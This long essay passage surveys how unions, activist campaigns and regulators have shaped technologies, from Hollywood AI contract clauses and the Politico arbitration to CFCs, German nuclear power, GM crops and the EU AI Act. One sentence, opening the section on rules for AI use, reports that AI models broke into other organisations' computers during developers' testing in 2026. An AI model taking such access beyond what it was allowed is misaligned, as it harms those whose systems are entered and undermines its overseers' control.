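The union got less than it wanted on synthetic performers. People had expected it to propose what was later called the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what a human would have earned in the role. The idea was similar to the musicians' royalty of 1943. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reported that the studios rejected it because they considered the use of synthetic performers still hypothetical.

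Instead the producers declared that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with both a human and a replica of one. They must first notify the union and bargain. If they break these promises, an arbitrator can award more than an actor's fee. The contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argued that this uncertainty would deter studios, and expected each case to take about a month. A delay that long could put off a producer with a tight schedule, but much will depend on how the first few arbitrators rule.

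The terms on AI training are much weaker. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026), a company must notify the union if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system, and the union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment. The actors got a similar clause for licences to outside companies, but it would seem not to cover a studio that trained a private model on its own films. Neither union gained a veto or a guaranteed share of the money. The directors' union won an employer-funded training programme in AI skills, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026).

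The actors' union has continued to spread its four-year agreements. In October 2026, its members ratified contracts for television animation (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

These contracts have not protected the number of jobs. A contract can set what a studio pays a writer and how it uses AI on a script, but it cannot make the studio commission the script. The Writers Guild says a contraction in the industry has left fewer jobs, which has strained its health fund. Studios were already cutting back after a boom in streaming, so AI is not the obvious cause. Most minimum rates for writers rose by 5 per cent when the 2023 deal took effect but by only 1.5 per cent in the first year of the 2026 deal, in which the union prioritised the health fund.

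### Do employers keep to the AI terms?

The clearest ruling so far comes from journalism. In 2024 journalists at Politico ratified a contract that required 60 days' notice and bargaining before management introduced AI tools that would significantly affect their work. It also required human oversight of AI in newsgathering. Politico then launched two tools without notice. One posted live summaries of political events on the site's homepage, and the other wrote reports for paying subscribers.

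The union filed grievances in August 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), an arbitrator ruled in November 2025 that the company had broken the contract with both tools. The summaries had contained factual errors that nobody corrected, and no editor had reviewed the reports. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) reports that the company agreed in May 2026, as a remedy, to close the report-writing tool and not to bring back the summaries.

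The union won everything it had asked for, but only after 21 months. By then the events that the live summaries had covered were long over. Between the union's two announcements, the number of journalists it said it represented at Politico and its sister publication fell from over 270 to over 225. The union gave no reason for the fall and did not link it to AI.

The Politico clause was fairly easy to enforce because anyone could tell whether management had given notice. Other promises are harder to check. Nieman Lab reported that a tentative contract at the publisher of Mashable and PC Mag prohibited layoffs or base pay cuts resulting from generative AI. An employer that wants to cut staff can usually give another reason, and the union would have to prove that AI was the real one.

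The musicians' union is testing a much older kind of clause in court. Its contract with the major record labels requires them to notify the union and pay musicians when they put a recording to a "new use". Universal and Warner sued the AI music companies Suno and Udio in 2024, then settled and licensed recordings to them. In June 2026 the union sued the two labels, claiming that training AI is a new use and that the musicians had received nothing. Universal replied that the clause applies only where another union agreement already sets a rate, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* (2026). Houghton's *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (2026) reported in September that a judge was considering whether to dismiss the case. A defeat for the union would suggest that unions cannot rely on broad wording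 to cover a technology nobody foresaw, and need to bargain over each new technology as it arrives.

### What a union needs in order to bargain

Employers made these bargains because they could not easily do without the workers. Compositors were the best Linotype operators available, and the dockworkers controlled every port along a coast. Workers can lose this leverage, as printers did once reporters could set their own type. AI may make actors easier to replace too, which is why the clause on replicas during strikes matters so much.

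A union also needs someone to bargain with. The musicians faced a small number of large record companies in 1942, and the Hollywood unions negotiate with one association that represents the big studios. But the company that trains an AI model is usually not the workers' employer. The musicians therefore sued their own labels, with which they had a contract, rather than Suno or Udio. The writers', actors' and musicians' unions could only support other people's copyright case against OpenAI. Their brief urged a federal judge not to let the company train on other people's work without permission (Phillips, 2026, *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case*).

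Finally, employers must have enough money to share. The Pacific shipping companies could afford $29 million because the new methods saved them more than that, and newspapers could pay Linotype operators well because each operator produced so much. Unions in a shrinking industry have less to bargain for. Where employers want a machine mainly because it eliminates the wage bill, unions can expect at most compensation for current workers.

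### Who is left out?

People who have not yet joined the trade are often the first to lose. The 1974 agreement protected New York's existing printers but not the young people who might have followed them. On the Pacific docks, the guarantees covered only fully registered men, not the partly registered and casual workers who did many of the same jobs. Because only current members vote on a contract, a union will tend to give up future jobs in return for present security.

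Most workers have no union to bargain for them. According to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026), unions represented 11.2 per cent of American workers in 2025, but only 4.4 per cent of those in computer occupations and 1.1 per cent of those in finance. The NewsGuild, which represents journalists, has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI terms. Union rules can also work against outsiders, as they did when the London compositors refused to let women and boys sort type.

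An AI clause protects only the people whose employer signed it, but a legislature could extend some of these gains to other workers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that Congress could easily turn union-negotiated rules into federal policy if it had the will. Parliament did something similar with the weavers' agreement of 1727.

Bargaining does even less for people a technology harms outside work. A union may share their concerns, or it may favour the technology because it brings jobs, which is one reason unions disagree about new data centres. The Politico journalists helped their readers because their contract required AI used in newsgathering to meet the newsroom's ethical standards. But a reader misled by one of the summaries could not have filed a grievance. And if the journalists had bargained only over pay and layoffs, the arbitrator would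 have had no reason to consider whether the summaries were accurate.

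## When have campaigns stopped a technology itself?

When a technology harms people outside work, they have no employer to bargain with. Since the 1970s many of them have instead asked governments and companies to stop the technology altogether, sometimes successfully. Campaigners helped end nearly all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and all nuclear power in Germany. More often they stopped a technology in one place while it continued elsewhere.

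### CFCs

General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s as a cheap, nontoxic refrigerant. Manufacturers later used them to propel hair spray, blow foam and clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drifted up to the stratosphere and broke down, releasing chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom could destroy many molecules of ozone. Ozone shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer.

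The campaign began with spray cans, which accounted for over half of American CFC use. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, helped Molina and Rowland hold a press conference to call for a boycott and a ban. The industry paid for full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*), and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists worked for the KGB. But Oregon banned CFC sprays, and in 1975 SC Johnson, a large household-products maker, announced it would stop using CFCs. Gillette and others followed. NRDC also petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal regulator, and the CPSC told its staff to draft a ban.

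The federal ban took effect in stages from October 1978. By then the boycott had already cut CFC releases from aerosols considerably. They fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978). The much lower price of the alternatives also helped, and it prompted Mexico's aerosol industry to lead its own switch.

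The 1978 ban regulated a use, since companies could still make CFCs for anything except most sprays. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) estimates that the ban cut CFC use in aerosols by about 95 per cent and total American CFC consumption by nearly half. But manufacturers used more and more CFCs in refrigerators, foams and solvents, and by 1985 the country consumed more than it had before 1974. European governments mostly let their own aerosol makers keep using CFCs. American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the ban, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

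DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete, and it later stopped funding the research. By then the pressure had eased, because the National Academy of Sciences had cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent and the Reagan administration did not want more rules. In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling steeply every spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and at first nobody could prove that CFCs had caused it, but it revived the campaign. In 1986, 79 European and American environmental groups called for an end to CFCs within ten years. That September DuPont came out in favour of international limits.

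Maxwell and Briscoe attribute DuPont's change of mind mainly to profit. CFCs were making the company little money, partly because the aerosol ban had left American factories with spare capacity. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill to make them, but customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere. DuPont also expected that, without a treaty, it would face strict American rules that did not bind its European competitors. The company said it had simply followed the science. In 1988 it did decide to stop making CFCs within days of a report on ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, but it had already been moving towards substitutes for two years.

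The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to freeze production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and to halve both by 1998. Falkner (2005) calls that agreement a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for all but essential uses. Developing countries got more time and a fund to pay their extra costs. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

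Campaigners deserve less credit for the 1987 treaty than for the aerosol ban, because by then the ozone hole had been discovered and DuPont, the largest producer, supported a treaty. They still deserve some credit, because DuPont preferred a treaty partly out of fear of domestic regulation, which NRDC had sued EPA in 1984 to obtain.

The restriction has lasted. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, said that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. The worst known breach involved CFC-11, which is used to make foam. NOAA (2021), the American atmospheric agency, reported that emissions rose from 2012 to 2017, although a worldwide production ban had taken effect in 2010. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11*, concluded that somebody in eastern China had been making it. Emissions fell sharply after scientists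 published their measurements and the Chinese authorities acted. Enforcement was possible because anyone who makes CFCs on a large scale eventually releases them into air that other countries can sample.

The ozone layer is expected to recover by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. New research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) suggests that space debris and emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

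Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15 per cent of the old uses switched to other fluorinated chemicals. For the rest, people found a different method, stopped the leaks or did without. Electronics companies, for instance, began washing circuit boards in water-based solutions or changed the process so the boards needed no cleaning, which spoiled DuPont's plan to sell them a substitute. The main side effect came from hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many cooling systems. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the treaty to cut HFCs too, which should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

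### German nuclear power

West German campaigners first tried to stop reactors from being built. In February 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, near the French border, and the utility never built it. The movement helped found the Green party, which entered the federal government in 1998 and negotiated a nuclear phase-out with the utilities. A 2002 law would have closed the last reactor in about 2022.

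In 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear reactors by 12 years on average. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima power station in Japan. Merkel suspended the extension within days and took the oldest reactors off the grid. Huge crowds demonstrated in German cities, and on 27 March the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold, to lead a state government for the first time. In June, the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close eight reactors immediately and the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three ran until 15 April 2023 because of the gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

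Fukushima explains the timing of Germany's decision to close its reactors better than the decision itself. France and Britain kept their reactors after the same accident. Germany had a party that owed its existence to the nuclear issue, a public that had been arguing about it for 35 years, and a phase-out law that the government had only just weakened.

Germany's nuclear exit was expensive, at least at first. Economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on German power stations to estimate what each would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity in the years after 2011. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The published version of 2022 gave a lower range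 of €3–8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. Separately, in a 2021 settlement, the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation.

The economists calculated those deaths from estimates of how much pollution people breathed and how dangerous it was, and the money total depends heavily on the value they gave to a life. This is a normal way to study air pollution and no reason to dismiss the result. The study's comparison is more open to objection, because it takes Germany's wind and solar power as given. The governments that closed reactors also subsidised renewables, and a country with plenty of nuclear electricity might have built less wind and solar. The 2002 law would also have closed many of the same reactors within about a decade, so the cost of the 2011 decision depends on whether a later government would have kept Merkel's extension. The annual cost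 has probably fallen too, since German coal power more than halved between 2013 and 2023.

Even so, burning less coal and keeping the reactors would have saved lives. The exit reduced the risk of a serious accident and the amount of new waste, but Jarvis and colleagues argue that these benefits outweigh the deaths only if one greatly overestimates the accident risk. Campaigners had focused on nuclear accidents, which were more frightening, and neglected the air pollution from coal that was killing people every year.

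Some other countries have since moved back toward nuclear power. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 law that had required the country to close its reactors and banned new ones. Swiss voters approved a ban on new reactors in 2017, but their government proposed lifting it in August 2025. Italy's cabinet backed a bill to bring nuclear power back almost four decades after a referendum had ended it. But Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has called his country's exit a serious strategic mistake, but it would be hard to undo even if parliament repealed the ban, because engineers have been dismantling the plants for years. In October 2025 they blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria.

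### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops had an easier target, because hardly any European farmers were growing them. Scientists make these crops by inserting genes in a laboratory, for example to let a plant survive weedkiller. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996, and that autumn Greenpeace activists protested at European ports when shipments of GM soya arrived. In March of that year, after years of reassurance, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Shoppers had little trust left in food regulators, and the new crops offered them no improvement in taste or price.

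Supermarkets gave way before governments did. In Britain, the Iceland chain removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998, and most of its competitors followed in 1999. A few activists turned to something close to machine-breaking. In July 1999, Lord Melchett, Greenpeace's British director, led volunteers who cut down part of a trial field of GM maize in Norfolk. The following year, a jury acquitted 28 of them of criminal damage.

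People disagree about when the European halt in approvals began and ended, because no law imposed it. The European Union approved its last GM product under the old rules in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM food. A World Trade Organization panel, ruling in 2006 on complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, found that a moratorium had existed in practice from June 1999 to August 2003, though the second date is only when the panel was set up. The next approval, in May 2004, allowed imports of a type of sweetcorn. The halt lasted about five and a half years from one approval to the next, or just under five from the declaration.

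This was a conditional moratorium, and the EU met the condition when it passed the labelling rules in 2003. European farmers still grew very few GM crops. The only one they grow commercially is an insect-resistant maize, which the EU approved in 1998 and which is planted mostly in Spain. BASF, a German chemical company, won approval for a starch potato in 2010 and gave up on it in 2012. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to refuse GM crops on their own territory, and 17 countries and four regions soon did. In the late 2010s European farmers planted about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

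The campaign against GM crops moved their cultivation abroad, but Europe never stopped using them. It imports millions of tonnes of soya a year, most of it genetically modified, to feed its animals, and shops do not have to label meat, milk or eggs from animals fed on it. The restriction would have had far more powerful opponents if it had forced European livestock farmers to find other feed.

The campaign changed what retailers sold and what several governments would vote for, so its influence is fairly clear. It may also have faced a divided industry. The economists Gregory Graff, Gal Hochman and David Zilberman argued in 2009 that European chemical companies were behind their American rivals in GM seeds and had pesticides to sell, so they had less reason to fight for the technology. DuPont's position on CFCs was similar in that a restriction was likely to hurt some producers less than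 others.

European farmers went on using conventional seed and other ways of controlling pests and weeds. Estimates of the harm this did are uncertain. In 2022 Emma Kovak and two colleagues calculated that growing GM crops in Europe as widely as other countries do could have cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, equal to 7.5 per cent of the EU's farm emissions. The calculation assumes that Europe would have had yield gains like those elsewhere, and that farmers abroad would then have cleared less land. Some research certainly left Europe, because BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina when it dropped its potato.

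Opposition to GM crops may have harmed poorer countries more. In 2002 Zambia's government refused GM maize as food aid during a severe shortage, citing health fears and the risk to its exports. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg blames European influence for keeping GM crops out of most of Africa, where low yields keep many farmers poor. African governments had reasons of their own, including distrust of foreign seed companies, so Europe's share of the blame is hard to measure.

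The EU is now loosening its rules for gene editing, which can change a plant's existing genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants came under the GM laws. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt gene-edited plants from most of those laws if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. The exemption would not cover plants edited for weedkiller tolerance, the trait that campaigners had attacked most often since 1996.

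### The SCoPEx experiment

Campaigners have also stopped a technology at the research stage. Solar geoengineering means cooling the earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example with fine particles in the stratosphere. In 2017 researchers at Harvard announced an outdoor test called SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment. A balloon would release up to two kilograms of mineral dust about 20 kilometres up, and instruments would measure how it behaved.

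The team wanted to begin with a test flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in June 2021, without releasing anything from the balloon. That February the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote a letter demanding that the project stop. They argued that geoengineering could have catastrophic effects and would give governments an excuse to go on burning fossil fuels, but they did not claim that the flight itself would hurt anyone. About five weeks later Harvard's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was due to launch the balloon, withdrew. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without ever flying the balloon.

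The letter was almost certainly the main reason the Swedish flight did not happen. It is less clear why the team gave up altogether three years later, since it could have looked for another site. The university was unusually easy to persuade because it had a reputation to protect, donors to reassure and no revenue at stake. Because the experiment was cancelled, its data were never collected. Supporters pointed out that it would have released less material than an ordinary aircraft does, and that governments might one day have to decide about geoengineering with little evidence beyond computer models.

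Private companies have since entered the field. In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons containing a few grams of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without permission. Mexico's government announced a ban in January 2023, and the company moved its launches to the United States, where it sells "cooling credits". Stardust Solutions, which has offices in Israel and the United States, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own particle and a way to spread it. The company says it would deploy them only at a government's request.

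It would be unfair to blame the Saami Council for these firms. Weather balloons are so cheap that Make Sunsets could have started whatever Harvard did, and Stardust wants to sell a service to governments, which was never Harvard's aim. But the campaign stopped a team that had promised to publish its results and had accepted oversight by an advisory committee. That removed one independent check on companies' claims about their own particles. Public research has resumed elsewhere. In 2025 a British government agency began funding a programme that includes small outdoor experiments.

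### Nuclear tests, the freeze and chemical weapons

Consumers cannot boycott weapons, so campaigners have had to persuade governments directly. The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan between 1949 and 1989. In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from an underground explosion. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was due to read poems on television, read an appeal against testing instead. Thousands of people soon met in Alma-Ata, then the capital, to found the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, and more than a million signed its petition. The authorities cancelled 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year, and the last explosion at the site took place on 19 October. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site in August 1991.

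The movement could not have organised so openly before Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship, and Gorbachev had already suspended Soviet tests once, from 1985 to 1987. But local protest moved the programme before politics in Moscow ended it. A general wish in Moscow to stop testing does not explain the move, because the Soviet military set off another bomb in October 1990 on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago with few people to object. Gorbachev announced a new moratorium a year later.

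Nobody has tested a nuclear weapon at Semipalatinsk for 37 years. Nuclear powers that gave up test explosions turned to computer simulation and experiments too small to start a chain reaction, so they could keep their weapons. The closed site was dangerous because Soviet scientists had abandoned plutonium in the tunnels, and scavengers went in to strip out copper cable. Kazakhstan, Russia and the United States took 17 years and spent about $150 million to seal up the plutonium. The collapse of the Soviet Union was more to blame for the danger than the campaign was.

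The American freeze campaign had a much broader goal. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York, and that autumn voters in several states backed a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one in October. The next month the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe.

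The campaign failed to get its halt, but it made arms control hard for Ronald Reagan to ignore. Reagan at first suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, but later told the protesters "I'm with you". In 1983 he told the secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose abolishing nuclear weapons to the Soviet leader. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argued in 1998 that public pressure had pushed the administration into negotiations earlier than it wanted. Others credit Gorbachev, or the military build-up that the campaign opposed. All three probably mattered. Protest helps to explain why Reagan was negotiating, but the talks had produced little before Gorbachev took power in 1985.

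The treaties that followed went further than a freeze. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed 2,692 of them. The START treaty of 1991 cut long-range weapons. Mainly because the Cold War ended, the two countries have since dismantled tens of thousands of warheads that a freeze in 1982 would have left in place. But the United States left the missile treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range warheads expired in February 2026. Some historians think Reagan announced a space-based missile shield in March 1983 partly to win the argument with the freeze campaign. The project cost billions of dollars and never produced a working shield.

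Governments have long restricted chemical weapons, more for military reasons than because of public horror at the gas attacks of the First World War. Gas worked poorly against an army with masks, it could blow back on the side that released it, and the enemy could reply in kind. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was a use rule that banned using these weapons in war but not possessing them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a capability ban that also covers development, production and stockpiles, though factories may still make chemicals such as chlorine for peaceful purposes. Its members finished destroying their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, in 2023. Yet Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, and Syria's government killed hundreds of people with sarin in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons after joining the convention. These rules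 have made chemical weapons rare, but governments have broken them when they thought they could escape punishment.

### Stopping a technology before or after people use it

Campaigners stopped the SCoPEx balloon in five weeks, but closing Germany's last reactor took 48 years, counting from the occupation at Wyhl. A campaign against an experiment faces only the people who want to run it. Once a technology is in use, its owners have invested money in it and its customers are used to having it. CFC makers needed something else to sell, German utilities wanted compensation, and people still needed refrigeration and electricity.

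Campaigners who act early cannot show that the technology has hurt anyone. The ozone hole and the Fukushima accident came after CFCs and nuclear power had been in use for decades. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described this as a dilemma: while a technology is easy to change, nobody can foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are obvious, changing it is slow and expensive. The GM campaign avoided the dilemma by drawing on public anger over the beef scandal, which had nothing to do with genetic modification. This worked politically, but it would have worked just as well whether or not GM crops were harmful.

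Early bans are also less final. Phasing out CFCs let companies profit from selling substitutes, which gave them a reason to defend the ban. Nobody profits in the same way from preventing a geoengineering test. The researchers still have their knowledge, and another team or a start-up can try again wherever the rules are looser.

Early victories can look more impressive than they are, because some of these technologies would have failed anyway. In 1971 the US Congress stopped paying for a supersonic airliner after environmental groups campaigned against its noise and its possible effect on the atmosphere. The project was also badly over budget. Andersen and colleagues link the end of such plans to a 1975 scientific assessment, but Congress had already cut the funding. Britain and France went ahead with their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, but only their two national airlines bought it,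 and just 14 aircraft entered commercial service.

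## How far can rules on AI use reach?

Rules on use offer one way out of Collingridge's dilemma. A government can let a technology spread, see which uses do harm, and set conditions on only those. Supporters think this suits AI especially well because one model has so many uses. But this approach depends on the assumption that harm comes from how somebody uses a finished product. In 2026, AI models broke into other organisations' computers while the models' developers were testing them.

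### The case for governing uses

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for regulating use in their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context, which the model often lacks. A marketing department and a criminal who wants to steal passwords may both ask for the same persuasive email. The signs of the criminal's plan are only in other software, which collects details about the victims and uses their stolen passwords. A model that refused to write such emails would mostly inconvenience honest people. Email filters and safer browsers can stop the fraud without affecting the marketing, and they work no matter who wrote the message.

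Existing regulators also know their fields. Before ChatGPT, American agencies were applying existing rules to predictive software in employment, credit, housing and public benefits, according to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025). In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders they had to give rejected applicants specific reasons even when an algorithm made the decision. A regulator can check whether a lender gave those reasons without knowing how the algorithm works.

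Some faults in AI tools appear only in use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool the software company Epic built to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. A limit on AI capabilities would not have helped these patients, because the tool was not capable enough.

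Rules on AI use are also fairly easy to correct. Share prices fell suddenly in the Flash Crash of 2010, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced new curbs, such as automatic pauses in trading. If a rule on one use turns out to be wrong, other uses will have continued in the meantime.

A Fortune (2026) opinion piece compares AI with people, arguing that the law does not lock everyone up just because everyone is capable of crime. The comparison works for most of what AI does. But governments restrict some things in advance, such as explosives, because waiting for the crime would allow too much harm.

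Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion out of concern about power. It argues for clear rules on how employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace human decision-makers, since companies would otherwise settle these matters alone. It portrays the Luddites as objecting to who controlled the machines, which fits the Nottinghamshire knitters better than the croppers. But it calls for rules on both the development and the deployment of AI.

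### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah's rules for AI prescribing let a regulator grant permission in stages. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review). The software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and check a weekly sample from then on. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

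These numbers provide only limited reassurance. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if the software makes no serious mistakes with the first 100 patients, its true error rate could still be about 3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent after 500 patients. That may be good enough for an acne cream, but it would not be for a heart drug. Because Utah is regulating a use, it can demand more evidence for riskier medicines. A rule on the underlying model would have to apply the same caution to both.

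### Prohibited and high-risk uses in the EU

The EU AI Act is a much broader attempt to regulate AI by use. Its strictest rules are the Article 5 prohibitions. The European Commission's *AI Act* counts nine, though some guides count the last as two. The first eight cover:

- harmful manipulation
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
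- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database
- reading emotions in workplaces and schools
- using biometric data to infer protected characteristics
- identifying people in public in real time for the police

The ninth prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems, including "nudification" apps, that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

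Even these prohibitions depend on context. An employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and police may use live facial recognition to look for a kidnapped child if a judge or independent authority agrees.

The next level covers high-risk uses. A system can fall into it by being a safety component of a product that the EU already regulates, such as a surgical robot, or by serving one of the purposes the Act lists, such as marking exams, sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan.

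The Act divides responsibility for a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer. In an example from the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the provider is a company that develops a CV-screening tool, and the deployer is a bank that uses it. The provider has to manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical records and design the tool so that people can oversee it. The bank has to follow the instructions, assign somebody competent to oversee the tool, and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

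None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for regulated products, but the bodies writing the technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The EU therefore delayed the duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties were due to start. The first of the missing standards came out in October. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given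 itself more time.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that "high-risk" categories can work well, because tasks within one field differ so much. A personnel department might use AI to reject applicants or just to read text from scanned forms. The Act partly addresses this by exempting systems that do only a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people. But the company selling the system makes the first judgement about which tasks are narrow.

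### The EU's rules on models

One chapter of the Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, rather than uses of AI. Parliament and the member states added it while they were negotiating the law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by their capabilities.

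All providers of these models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models also have to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties apply to a model however its customers use it but, like the Article 5 prohibitions, they don't limit how powerful it may be.

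The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on AI models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed but Meta did not (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

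| Part of the AI Act | What it regulates | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | Use | Illegal since February 2025 |
| Sexual images without consent and child abuse material | Use | Illegal since 2 December 2026 |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | Use | Applies since August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The model | Applies since August 2025, enforced since August 2026 |
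| Listed high-risk purposes | Use | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Use | Starts 2 August 2028 |

The EU is enforcing its rules on models but not yet its most detailed rules on uses. This is roughly the reverse of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The delay also suggests that rules on uses take longer to write, because each field needs its own standards and enforcers.

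### City bans on police facial recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. Boston, Minneapolis and others followed. These bans are use rules, because they apply to certain users and leave the technology legal for everybody else. San Francisco's first version accidentally outlawed city employees' iPhones, which unlock by recognising the owner's face, and the city amended the ban in December 2019.

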